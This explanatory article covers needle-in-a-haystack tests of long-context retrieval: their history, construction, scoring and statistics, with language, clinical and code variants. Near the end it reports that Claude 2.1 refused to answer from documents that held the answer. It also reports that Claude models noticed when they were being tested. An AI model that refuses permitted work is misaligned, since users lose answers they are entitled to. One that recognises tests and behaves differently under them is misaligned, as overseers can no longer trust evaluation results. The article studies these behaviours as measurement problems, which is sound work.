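# Needle-in-a-haystack tests of long-context retrieval in language models, from text to images, video, audio and time series

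## What the test measures and where it came from

A needle-in-a-haystack test checks whether a language model can find one piece of information in a very long input. The tester takes a long text, plants an unrelated sentence in it, and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In *NeedleBench*, a set of such tests in English and Chinese, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted the sentence "Hidden on Emerald Island is the legendary Stardust Shard" among English essays by the investor Paul Graham. At the end of the text, they asked which legendary item is hidden on Emerald Island. A model that names the Stardust Shard passes. The tester then moves the sentence or lengthens the text, and asks again.

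The planted sentence is the needle, and the long text around it is the haystack. Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Testers measure the haystack's length in tokens and give the needle's depth as a percentage of that length, so 0% is the start and 50% is the middle. Recall is the share of planted items the model returns correctly. With one needle per trial, recall over twenty trials is the number of right answers divided by twenty.

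### What a model must do to pass

A model has to take in the whole input, locate the needle, use it to answer the question, and state the answer. A failure at any of these steps results in the same score of zero.

A model fails to take in the input when the text is longer than it was trained to handle. *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023), a post by LMSYS Org, the research group behind the Vicuna chatbot, gives a clear example. The original LLaMA models, trained on about 2,000 tokens at a time, scored perfectly on inputs below that length and close to zero above it. Models also split text into tokens differently, so a haystack that fits one model's context window can be too long for another's, and part of the prompt is cut off. Li and colleagues left some of the window unused for this reason.

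The test is meant to measure how well a model can locate the needle, and many models have done worse when the needle was in the middle of the input.

Using the needle is a separate skill from finding it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) gave models real questions along with only the document that contained the answer, which left almost nothing to search for. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 88.3% right and Claude-1.3 got 76.1%, though some answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently, since the scoring looked for set answer strings. This kind of score is an oracle baseline, the score a model gets when it receives the relevant evidence directly, and it serves as a ceiling for the version with a haystack. The basic needle question makes using the needle as easy as possible, because the needle contains the answer word for word.

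LMSYS Org saw models agree to state the number and then fail to state it. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, LongChat-13B tended to write program code for looking up the value instead of giving the value. LMSYS Org reworded its prompts and then computed accuracy only over replies that followed the instruction. This is a reasonable way to isolate retrieval, but it excludes failures that would annoy a user.

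### Why the planted fact is invented

Liu and colleagues also asked the models their real questions without any documents. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of them correctly from its training. When they gave it 20 or 30 documents with the relevant one in the worst position, its accuracy fell below that figure. From a score of 60% alone, a tester could not tell how much of it came from the input.

A model that hasn't read the haystack scores roughly zero when the needle is an invented fact. Li and colleagues made their needles "abstract and nonexistent in the real world" for this reason. But a published needle can end up in the training data of later models, so a new random number for each trial is safer.

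Planting the fact also lets the tester choose its position, whereas moving a key figure in a real report may spoil the text. The tester can place the needle 10% of the way through the haystack and then 90%, keeping the haystack, question and answer the same, so a consistent difference between the two scores must come from position. The tester can also measure the effect of length by adding or removing filler and changing nothing else.

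### Ancestors

The underlying task, associative recall, is far older than long context windows. Given one item, a network must produce the item that belongs with it. (Elsewhere, "recall" means a score.) According to *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), early neural network researchers built systems for this task, guided by psychological models of human memory. Such work goes back at least to 1969, and the networks that John Hopfield proposed in 1982 are a well-known example.

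Graves and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, used a version that already looks much like a needle test. They showed a network a list of items, each a random pattern of 18 bits, then showed one of the items again and required the network to produce the item that had followed it. The content was random, a cue picked out one right answer, and the experimenters could make the list as long as they wanted. Training lists held two to six items. Their own network, which could write to and read from an external memory, learned the task almost without error in about 30,000 training episodes, while a standard recurrent network had not done so after a million. The best variant stayed nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest it had trained on.

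Arora and colleagues illustrated the task with letters and numbers. Given the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, a model should predict 4 if the next letter is A and 3 if it is B. Predicting ordinary prose often requires the same kind of recall. For example, a text may explain what "Hakuna Matata" means and use the phrase again 500 words later, and a model has to use the earlier explanation to predict the next word well.

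Arora and colleagues also showed early on that a simple recall test can miss a weakness that affects how well models predict ordinary text. They compared models built on attention, which lets a model weigh every earlier token when it predicts the next one, with models built on gated convolutions, which mix tokens in fixed patterns and need less computation. The attention models predicted ordinary text better, and failures of associative recall accounted for 82% of the gap on average, although only 6.4% of the tokens required such recall. Yet the convolution models had solved the older recall test, which used one question per input and a small vocabulary, at most input lengths. They fell behind when the test used several questions per input, at varying positions, and a large vocabulary.

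The name "needle in a haystack" was in use for a long-text test by August 2022. Ivgi and colleagues (2022) used it as a heading in *Efficient Long-Text Understanding with Short-Text Models* for a test of SLED, their method for running short-input models over long documents. They took questions from SQuAD, a standard question set based on Wikipedia paragraphs, and placed the paragraph containing the answer among nine others. SLED scored 87.6 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, against 88.1 for an oracle given only the right paragraph. The test used real facts, and the researchers trained the models on the task beforehand, but later needle tests mostly dropped both features.

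Three tests from the spring and summer of 2023 led directly to the modern form. *Landmark Attention* (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023) used passkey retrieval to show that its method let LLaMA 7B, trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens, handle much longer ones. The prompt begins with a warning that important information is hidden in a lot of irrelevant text. Then comes repeated filler: "The grass is green. The sky is blue. The sun is yellow," and a couple of equally uninformative sentences. At a random point in the filler, the prompt gives a pass key twice, a random number between 1 and 50,000. The last line asks for it. Mohtashami and Jaggi ran 50 trials at each length and scored the first whole number in the reply. The unmodified model could find the key slightly beyond 2,048 tokens but failed completely at longer lengths, while the modified one still found it at 32,000.

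Passkey retrieval varied the prompt's length and moved the key from trial to trial. The published curve averages over the key's positions, so it would not show a weakness at one particular depth. The key is also easy to find, because nothing else in the prompt looks like a number.

Line retrieval, which LMSYS Org published in June 2023, is harder. The input is a long list of lines, each pairing a random label such as "torpid-kid" with a number such as 24169, and the model must give the number on one particular line. Every other line is a distractor, meaning text that resembles the needle but does not answer the question. LMSYS Org adapted the task from the earlier Little Retrieval Test, which used numbered lines. The line numbers confused smaller models, so LMSYS Org replaced them with random words, which kept trouble with numerals from being mistaken for poor memory. It paired line retrieval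 with a coarser task, naming the first topic of a long conversation. Each topic runs to 400 tokens or more, so a model can answer correctly even if it locates only roughly the right part of the input.

The group wanted to check advertised context lengths. MPT-7B-storywriter had a claimed context length of 84,000 tokens, but at 16,000 it named the right topic barely half the time and the right number about 30% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 scored close to perfect at the lengths tested. For many open models in mid-2023, the context window was little more than the amount of text the software would accept.

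Key-value retrieval, from Liu and colleagues in July 2023, removes natural language from the test because models may react differently to different wording, which would blur the measurement. The haystack is a block of JSON, a format for storing data as labelled entries, and both the labels (keys) and the contents (values) are random 128-bit identifiers. The model receives one key and must return its value, which requires only an exact match. Liu and colleagues used lists of 75, 140 or 300 pairs, with 500 examples of each, and moved the target pair through the list to measure accuracy by position. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect throughout, but the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped to 45.6% at its worst position among 300 pairs. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, includes the task at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, with the target at six depths.

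Most parts of the test already existed when Greg Kamradt published his code, *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023), that November. He planted a tip about eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park in Paul Graham's essays and questioned GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 about it. This needle made for a weaker test than a random number, because the park is real and a model could name it without finding the needle. Kamradt added a haystack of varied, readable prose, tests across the full advertised context windows of two leading commercial models (128,000 and 200,000 tokens), and, most importantly, a way of showing the results. His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, arrange the scores in a grid with context length along one side and needle depth along the other. Each cell holds the result for one combination, so a weak region shows up as a patch.

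### Why the test spread

In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) explain that earlier work mostly judged long-context models by their loss, the average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. Most tokens can be predicted from the words just before them, so a model can fail to retrieve a fact 50,000 tokens back with little effect on its average loss. Fu and colleagues trained models on two different data mixtures and found very different retrieval despite similar loss. When they ran the needle test on models that all advertised long inputs, LongChat scored 18.0, YaRN-Mistral 57.4, LongLoRA 70.0, GPT-4 Turbo 87.1, and their own retrained 7-billion-parameter model 88.0. In their charts, a green cell means that the model could recite the needle and a red one that it could not. A dashed line marks the length on which the model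 trained, so readers can see whether retrieval fails beyond it.

Older benchmarks could not easily fill this gap. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the available long-context tests and found that those built on realistic material mostly averaged between 8,000 and 20,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues skipped three such benchmarks because documents of that size were too short for a study of 128,000 tokens. A script can generate needle, passkey, line and key-value tests at any length, with the answers known in advance, so no annotator has to read a 300-page document and think up a question.

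Needle-in-a-haystack tests are easy to make but can be expensive to run. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only part of their material because the full set would have cost more than $6,000 at 2023 prices. Kamradt's grid for Claude 2.1 had 1,225 cells averaging about 100,000 tokens each, or about 120 million input tokens for one chart.

Developers came to use the test as a routine check. The team behind Lucie-7B, an open multilingual model, extended its context window to 32,000 tokens and then tested it with Kamradt's sandwich needle. The heat map in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) is green up to nearly 34,000 tokens, except for two cells near the top of the longest inputs, which turned green after a final stage of training. A red region would have been a clear sign that the extension had failed, but a green map is now weaker evidence that a model handles long inputs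 well. Hsieh and colleagues found in 2024 that almost all of the 17 models they tested were nearly perfect on the basic test but lost a great deal of accuracy on harder tasks as inputs grew.

Researchers still use the design when they want a controlled measurement. *Memory as a cache* (2026), a study of new model architectures, tests associative recall by planting an eight-token key and a one-token value in ordinary web text at set distances from the question, with 1,024 trials per cell. In *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) needed filler that no model should mistake for the answer, so they reused the earlier text about green grass and blue sky.

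## Building and running the basic test

Many testers still follow Kamradt's procedure, and his code is available as a Python package, *needlehaystack*. Each step involves several decisions, some of which change the score considerably.

### Preparing the needle and the haystack

The tester starts with the needle and its question. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) used Kamradt's sandwich needle two years after he published it, by which time it could have been in models' training data. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) avoids this risk with a "magic word", a long random identifier that is new for every trial. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses a passphrase of five random letters and digits. Even if all the letters are capitals, there are about 60 million possible passphrases, so a model will almost never guess the right one.

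The haystack must not contain a second answer. To check for one in *Context Rot* (2025), researchers at the database company Chroma split their haystacks into passages of one to three sentences and read the ten closest in meaning to the question. A simpler check is to ask the question with no needle in the text. If the model still gives the expected answer, that answer came from its training or from the filler. *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports doing this with the sandwich question, and GPT-4 replied that it could not find the information.

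For the filler, Kamradt joined Paul Graham's essays end to end. If a collection is too short, a script can repeat it. The order of the essays should stay the same from run to run. The *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) reports that the test code it used did not fix the order, and that this sometimes changed the scores significantly. Testers can shuffle the essays to average over many orders, but they should record the random seed so that others can rebuild the same prompts.

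The script then trims the filler to length. The context window has to hold the instructions, question and answer as well as the haystack, so Kamradt's code subtracts 200 tokens from every input length by default. That is enough for a short answer, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers and needs a much larger reserve. Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, a version maintained by the UK AI Security Institute, measures the longest needle, question and answer and sets the haystack's length accordingly. Any cut should come out of the filler, because cutting the end of the prompt may remove the question, and the model will then fail however well it retrieves.

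### Planting, asking and scoring

To place a needle at 40% depth in a 10,000-token haystack, the script counts 4,000 tokens from the start and then moves back to the end of the previous sentence. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) explains that exact positions would have split sentences and ended the filler abruptly, unlike normal use. Moving back makes the true depth slightly smaller than the stated one. The difference is negligible in a long text, but in a 1,000-token text, depths of 0.89%, 1.19% and 1.60% are only 9, 12 and 16 tokens from the start. All three probably fall within the first sentence, so their grid cells may contain the same prompt.

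The question usually goes after the haystack. Testers generally set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. They should save the full replies, since a score alone does not explain a failure. Kamradt's code can also save every prompt, though this creates some very large files.

If the needle is a random code, a script can score the reply by checking whether it contains the code. A sentence is harder to score because a model can reword it. Kamradt had a second model grade each reply against the needle, giving 1 for an unrelated answer, 3, 5 or 7 for partial matches, and 10 for a fully accurate one. Inspect Evals gives the grader only the question, the correct answer and the reply, so the grader doesn't have to process the haystack. Almost every grade in Inspect Evals' published runs was a 1 or a 10, so the scale gave little more information than pass or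 fail. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* gave points for each keyword in the reply instead of using a grader. A word-for-word copy of the needle scored five points and a copy with corrected grammar scored four, so the score distinguished copying from rewriting.

The tester repeats these steps for every cell of the grid, averages the scores in each, and colours the cells on a scale from red to green. Kamradt made his heat maps from a pivot table and added the labels in Google Slides.

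### Kamradt's two runs

Kamradt tested GPT-4 Turbo on 8 November 2023, at 15 lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens and 15 depths. He ran the tests at the larger lengths twice. According to *LLM Context Length Testing*, recall began to weaken at large lengths when the fact was between 10% and 50% depth. The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, a news report from the time, put the start of the decline at 73,000 tokens and reported that GPT-4 found a fact placed at the beginning, whatever the length.

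The Claude 2.1 run followed on 21 November and used 35 text lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and 35 depths. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* reports that Claude found almost every fact at the very top or bottom of the text. Accuracy began to fall at about 24,000 tokens and fell sharply above about 90,000. Anthropic later raised the score greatly with a small change to the prompt, so the red area overstated how often Claude had failed to find the fact.

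Kamradt's code can space the depths evenly or along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that packs them towards the two ends. The depths in the Claude run fit this formula:

depth = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.1(x − 50)))

Here x goes from 0 to 100 in 34 equal steps, with the first and last depths set to exactly 0% and 100%. Twenty of the 35 depths lie in the first or last tenth of the text, and only seven lie between 25% and 75%. This spacing shows the edges in detail, but every row of the heat map has the same height, so the middle half of the text takes up only a fifth of the picture.

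Sigmoid spacing also distorts the average over the grid. A model that finds every needle except those between 25% and 75% depth would score 80% on the sigmoid grid, although it would miss half of all needles placed at random. Evenly spaced depths avoid this problem. A tester who wants extra detail at the edges can keep the sigmoid spacing and weight each row by the share of the text it represents.

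### What a grid costs

The number of input tokens a grid uses is roughly the number of calls times the average input length. For GPT-4, 15 lengths and 15 depths required 225 calls. The lengths averaged 64,500 tokens, so one pass through the grid used about 14.5 million input tokens, not counting the repeats. The same calculation gives about 123 million for the larger Claude grid. At $3 per million input tokens, the two grids would cost about $44 and $369. Doubling both the number of lengths and the number of depths quadruples the cost.

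Time can be the tighter limit for researchers who run an experimental model on their own hardware. *Hierarchical Global Attention (HGA)* (2026) used inputs of about 65,000 tokens to test a method for reading long inputs with less computation. The unoptimised code took 16 to 22 minutes to produce the first token of each answer. The paper reports a result of 100% from three trials, one each at 25%, 50% and 75% depth. At that speed, a thousand trials would have taken almost two weeks.

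### How many trials a cell needs

Three passes out of three is weak evidence that a model finds the needle reliably. A model that finds it with probability p passes n independent trials in a row with probability p^n. Setting p^n to 5% gives the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on p after n straight passes, 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 22% for two passes and 37% for three. A model that finds the needle 37% of the time will pass all three trials about one time in twenty.

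| Trials in a cell, all passed | Lowest true rate supported | Input tokens for a 15 × 15 grid up to 128,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14.5 million |
| 2 | 22% | 29 million |
| 3 | 37% | 44 million |
| 20 | 86% | 290 million |
| 59 | 95% | 856 million |
| 299 | 99% | 4.3 billion |

A heat map with one or two trials per cell hides this uncertainty, since a green cell looks the same after one pass as after three hundred. If a model finds the needle 90% of the time at every length and depth, a 15 × 15 map with one trial per cell will show about 22 red cells, and some of them will probably touch and look like a weak region. Conversely, a block of nine cells where the true rate is 80% will come out entirely green about 13% of the time.

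An intermediate colour on Kamradt's GPT-4 map may represent only two replies. Of the map's 27 cells below 100%, 18 read 55%, 65% or 85%. On his grading scale, these are the averages of a perfect 10 with a 1, a 3 or a 7, so most of the intermediate cells probably record one perfect reply and one worse one. One pass in two trials is compatible with almost any true pass rate, from about 1% to 99%.

*Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K* repeated the test in the weak region, with lengths from 60,000 to 120,000 tokens and depths from 20% to 80%. GPT-4 found the needle in all 49 combinations of length and depth, each tried once. Twenty of these were above 73,000 tokens and no deeper than 50%, where Kamradt had seen failures. If GPT-4's true success rate there were 70%, it would pass all twenty less than once in a thousand attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The prompts went straight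 to OpenAI's service instead of through LangChain, a software library that the post suggests may have caused the earlier failures. The post includes no run with LangChain for comparison, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

The software that feeds text to a model can change the test result. LlamaIndex's *Stress-Testing Long Context LLMs with a Recall Task* hid a sentence about a man's favourite snack in Uber's annual report for 2021. The report ran to about 290,000 tokens, more than GPT-4 could take in, so the software split it up and combined the answers. GPT-4 named the snack at 8 of 11 depths when the software passed a running answer from one part to the next, but at only 2 of 11 when the software summarised the parts separately and merged the summaries. The model, needle and document were the same both times. Such a test measures the model and software together, and the tester should report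 the result as theirs combined.

Detecting small differences between models also takes many trials. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) reports testing a family of models at 15 depths per length, with three runs each. At the maximum length, the largest model scored 94% and the middle one 91%. If each run included one question per depth, each score rests on 45 trials. The standard error, the typical gap between a measured rate and the true one, would then be about four points, so a three-point difference could easily be chance.

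Researchers who want precise estimates use hundreds of trials. *Multimodal Needle in a Haystack* (2024), a version with images, compared sample sizes from 100 to 1,000 and found that accuracy stabilized only after about 500. For a model that passes half the time, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 trials, 2.2 with 500 and 1.6 with 1,000. *Memory as a cache* ran 1,024 trials per grid cell and supported the results with a second, independently written program that ran 384 per cell.

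The trials also have to differ. Sending the same prompt twice at temperature zero usually produces nearly the same reply, so the second trial adds almost no information. By default, Inspect Evals uses the same needle in every trial, so twenty passes would be good evidence about that needle but much weaker evidence about needles in general. It can also draw a new needle at random for each trial, which is better for most purposes.

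On a limited budget, a coarse grid with more trials per cell is usually the better choice. Six lengths that double from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens average 42,000. With five depths and 20 trials per cell, the test takes 600 calls and about 25 million tokens. That is less than twice the tokens needed for a single pass through a 15 × 15 grid, and each cell has 20 trials instead of one. A tester who already has a fine grid with single trials can pool neighbouring cells, for example into thirds of the text. The tester should choose the groups before looking at the map, because a group drawn around a red patch will always look weak.

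A second heat map can show how much the scores in each cell vary between runs. It distinguishes a model that always gives half-right answers from one that answers half the needles fully and misses the rest, though both would average 50%. Inspect Evals includes such a map for two Mistral models, with ten runs for the smaller model and five for the larger. Where the smaller model did badly, its scores also varied a lot, which suggests that particular needles or passages caused the low scores.

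### How the haystack changes the result

Filler affects the score even when it has nothing to do with the question, and repeated filler can stop the test from measuring the effect of length. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) studies a type of model that stores what it has read in a dictionary at each layer. It tested the model on RULER's simplest task, with 500 prompts per length. The haystack in this task repeats the same few sentences about green grass and blue sky. The first layer receives the same input with every repetition, so its dictionary stops changing after the first one. The second layer's dictionary stops changing after the second repetition, and so on. Once there are as many repetitions as layers, more filler makes no difference to the answer. Such a model could score the same at a thousand tokens and at a million, and the result would not show how well it handles a long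 document.

Chroma tested 18 models on different haystacks, using 8 input lengths and 11 needle depths. Shuffling a haystack's sentences, which kept its topic but destroyed its line of argument, consistently affected the scores. Chroma also placed needles about writing advice and search technology in two haystacks, Graham's essays and scientific papers. In the essays, models found the search needles significantly more often than the writing needles, which blended in with the text. In the papers, they found both kinds about equally often. Two topics are too few to establish a rule, but a tester who changes both the haystack and the model cannot tell which one changed the score.

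#### Other languages

The simplest way to adapt the test to another language is to translate the needle and use filler text in that language. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) builds each haystack from Wikipedia in the chosen language and translates the English needles with Google Translate. The process is fully automatic, but a clumsy translation may stand out from the surrounding text or no longer match the question.

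For *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) had native speakers translate the instructions and 100 vocabulary words from English into 25 other languages, which cost $492 in total. They used one book per language as filler and ran 50 examples of each task per language at each of four context lengths. In the single-needle task, the gap in accuracy between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11 percentage points at 8,000 tokens to 34 at 128,000.

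Across the needle tasks at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, models averaged 88% in Polish, 83.9% in English and 62.1% in Chinese. Kim and colleagues could not explain the poor result for Chinese. Since each language had only one book, the test cannot separate the difficulty of a language from that of its book, and some of the wrong answers suggest that the books mattered. In German, Qwen2.5 7B gave the "magic number" as 1600, which it had taken from a line about a character who lives 1,600 metres above sea level. In Chinese, the key was the ordinary word for "book", and OpenAI's o3-mini-high answered 2, based on a passage about a book filled with two characters. A rare or invented key would make such mix-ups less likely.

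The language of the instructions also affects accuracy. When Kim and colleagues switched the instructions for a 128,000-token Korean text from Korean to English, average accuracy rose from 61% to 78%. With a 64,000-token English text, switching the instructions from English to Korean lowered it from 91% to 71%. A low score in Korean therefore partly reflects difficulty following Korean instructions, and trying instructions in both languages can help a tester isolate retrieval.

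Token counts make languages hard to compare because models can split the same text into very different numbers of tokens. One Tamil document came to 42,124 tokens for Gemini and 103,990 for Qwen. A tester can give both models the same text, which gives Qwen far more tokens, or the same number of tokens, which gives Gemini far more text. Kim and colleagues used equal token counts for their main results to study the effect of length. They also tested the models on the same text, and the ranking barely changed. Using the same text is more useful for someone choosing a model to read Tamil contracts.

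#### Clinical text

A needle about an unrelated topic, such as a sandwich, stands out in a medical record. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) therefore made needles that fit the medical setting. They wrote eight templates for French medical facts, such as a drug dose, a blood pressure reading or an allergy, and filled in the details from short lists. A needle might record 200 mg of morphine given intravenously. In half of the examples, the document lacked the fact in question and instead contained one from the same template with different details, such as 500 mg of tramadol given by mouth, so spotting a sentence about medication was not enough.

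The models were small encoders, which turn text into a list of numbers and do not write replies. Touchent and de la Clergerie trained a separate classifier to judge from those numbers whether the document contained a given fact. Guessing would score 50%. An encoder trained only to fill in missing words scored 51.6%, and one that also spent part of its training predicting the next word scored 62.2%.

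The test set had 225 pairs of examples, enough to make the overall difference fairly credible. But they were split across five lengths and three positions, leaving only about 15 pairs per combination. The weaker encoder's accuracy fell from 57% on the shortest documents to 43% on the longest, which the researchers interpreted as a loss of information over distance. With about 45 pairs at each length, however, guessing would often score seven points above or below the 50% expected by chance, so the encoder may have failed at every length.

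#### Program code

Code is a natural source of needles. *Bug In The Code Stack* (2024) assembled Python programs from small blocks, planted a syntax error in them, and asked models to find it. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) used real questions about software in Java and in COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still rely on. Their needle was the code needed to answer the question, which they put at the start, middle or end of unrelated code, at context lengths of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

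The needle's position greatly affected some models' accuracy. In COBOL at 64,000 tokens, IBM's Granite-4-8B answered 7 of 45 questions correctly (15.6%) with the needle at the start, 16 (35.6%) with it in the middle and 28 (62.2%) with it at the end, far too wide a spread for chance. In Java at 128,000 tokens, the same model's accuracy rose from 39.5% with the needle at the start to 64.0% with it at the end. Chroma had found no notable effect of position with simpler needles a year earlier, so a test that shows no position effect on prose may still show one on code.

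The answer format also changed the scores. Granite's score rose from 15.6% to 57.8% when Maharaj and colleagues offered multiple-choice options. A model can sometimes guess the right option or match its wording to the code, so the higher score overstates how well it would answer a programmer's open question. A wrong answer to an open question does not prove that the model missed the needle, because these questions also require it to understand the code.

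Maharaj and colleagues also concluded that reliable context lengths are shorter in COBOL than in Java. With the needle at the start and no options, Llama-3.1-405B fell from 65.4% at 32,000 tokens to 40.0% at 128,000 in COBOL, but only from 62.3% to 52.6% in Java. They asked the same 114 Java questions at every length, whereas the COBOL percentages fit sets of 26, 45 and 75 questions at the three lengths. Some of the drop in COBOL may therefore come from harder questions in the largest set.

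## Telling a retrieval failure from a refusal or a scoring error

In December 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, responded to Kamradt's poor result for Claude 2.1 with a small change to the prompt. It started the model's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The score on Anthropic's own evaluation rose from 27% to 98% (Willison, 2023, *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*).

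The change works because a language model writes its reply in order and cannot go back to edit it. Without the added words, Claude 2.1 often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer about the most fun thing to do in San Francisco. When the reply already starts with those words, the natural way to continue is to copy a sentence from the documents. Claude 2.1 could hardly have copied the right sentence without finding it, so most of the low score did not come from needles it was unable to find. Some of the gain may have come from better searching, since the added words also direct the model to look for a single relevant sentence.

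Anthropic itself attributed the failures to reluctance. AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* quotes the company as saying that it had trained Claude 2.1 not to answer from a document that lacked enough information to justify the answer. Anthropic believed this training had made the model less likely to answer from out-of-place sentences. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes one of the company's examples, a legal text with a line in the middle declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day". Claude 2.1 would not acknowledge the holiday when asked about it. Anthropic did not see the same problem with sentences that belonged in the document, although the added words improved those scores too.

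The wording of the test gave the model another reason to decline. Kamradt's needle named the "best" thing to do in San Francisco, but his question asked for the "most fun" thing, so a strict reader could reasonably reply that the text did not answer the question.

A serious objection to Anthropic's fix is that the added words assume a relevant sentence exists. If none does, the model still has to write something after the colon, and it may copy an irrelevant sentence or make one up. The 98% score doesn't measure either problem, because it comes from documents that contained the needle. Someone searching a real contract doesn't know in advance whether the answer is there.

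A gentler method is to ask the model for supporting quotations before its answer. Anthropic's documentation recommended this by August 2024, according to *Long context prompting tips* (Willison, 2024). If the model finds no supporting quotations, it can report that. A script can also search the haystack for each quotation to find any that the model invented.

### Refusals can grow with length

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, studied the opposite change, an instruction that encourages refusals. They planted invented facts in Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and gave four models 30 questions at a time, including some about facts the text did not contain. In their standard prompt, they asked for the most logical answer the text supported. In the stricter one, they told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was missing,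 and added "Don't make it up."

With its full 272,000-token window in use, ChatGPT-5-mini gave 89% of the planted facts correctly under the standard prompt and 72% under the strict one. It also invented fewer answers under the strict prompt, and its score on questions about missing facts rose from 73% to 90%. The other three models, at their own maximum lengths, lost only one or two points on planted facts under the strict prompt.

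Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute ChatGPT-5-mini's loss to refusals. Their grader gave zero to both refusals and wrong answers, so the scores alone do not prove this, but the added instruction calls for little besides refusals. Most of the loss occurred when the input filled more than 60% of the window and the facts lay in the middle or later part of the text. A heat map of refusals can therefore look like a heat map of failed retrieval. Claude 2.1 fits the same pattern. It found nearly every needle in Kamradt's shorter texts, even though the needle, a sentence about a sandwich, was just as out of place there.

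One possible reason is that the signal a model gets from the needle weakens as the text grows. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest that a model refuses when its confidence falls below some threshold. If so, the same weak signal could produce a right answer under a permissive prompt and a refusal under a strict one, and there would be no sharp distinction between refusing and failing to retrieve. Running the grid under both prompts still shows how much of the score depends on the instruction.

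### Anthropic's revised test

Anthropic rebuilt the test for its next models and described it in *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). For every prompt, a script picked one of 30 needle-question pairs at random, so that one odd needle could not determine the result. The haystack was either Paul Graham's essays or a mixture of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. Each combination of length and depth had 20 variations, ten per haystack, each with newly selected background articles.

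Anthropic kept a version of the added words, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:", because it "improves recall by reducing refusals". It used its own version of the test again in June 2024 for the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*.

| Model | Average recall, all lengths | Average recall at 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.9% | 91.9% |
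| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Claude 2.1 did slightly better at 200,000 tokens than two of the models that replaced it. Much of the difference between Kamradt's red map for Claude 2.1 and the green maps for Claude 3 came from the prompt, so comparing the maps exaggerates the improvement in retrieval.

The 99.4% for Opus measures how often it can produce the needle when the prompt discourages refusals. This is the right figure for someone studying retrieval, but a company whose customers will type plain questions also needs the score without that prompt wording. By mid-2024 the test could barely distinguish the best models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed only about three needles in a thousand.

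### The pizza-topping reply

One of Opus's replies in this test attracted wide attention in March 2024. The needle was a sentence calling figs, prosciutto and goat cheese the most delicious pizza topping combination and citing an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association". Opus quoted the sentence correctly, then added that it did not fit with documents about programming languages, startups and finding work you love, and might have been put there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

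Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at Anthropic, published the reply on X. In the post, which VentureBeat reprinted, he wrote that he had never seen a language model do this and that Opus had recognised that the test was artificial. He argued that the industry should therefore move to more realistic evaluations. Anthropic also warned that the contrived nature of the task could become a limitation as models improved.

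The reply is good evidence that Opus noticed the topic mismatch and could suggest a test as one explanation, but weak evidence that it can recognise tests in general. Anthropic reported such remarks "in certain instances" without giving a rate, and staff picked this one because it was striking.

It is also poor evidence of self-awareness. VentureBeat pointed out that Opus could have learned about needle tests from its training data. The public web data for Claude 3 ended in August 2023, three months before Kamradt released his test, but passkey retrieval was already public by then, and Anthropic also trained on data it had generated itself. Jim Fan, a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, argued that apparent self-awareness comes from matching patterns in training data written by people, who favour replies they find acceptable or interesting (quoted in Showmetech, 2024).

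For a tester, whether spotting the needle changes the model's answer matters more than why the model can spot it. The pizza reply doesn't show whether the answer would change, because it begins with Anthropic's added words. Opus's doubts appear only after the prompt had steered it to quote the needle. Without the added words, Opus might have answered anyway or declined as Claude 2.1 did.

#### What later system cards report

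Developers now look for this behaviour and describe it in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In October 2025 Fortune reported, citing the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the model often recognised when it was being tested. Its replies to safety researchers included "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

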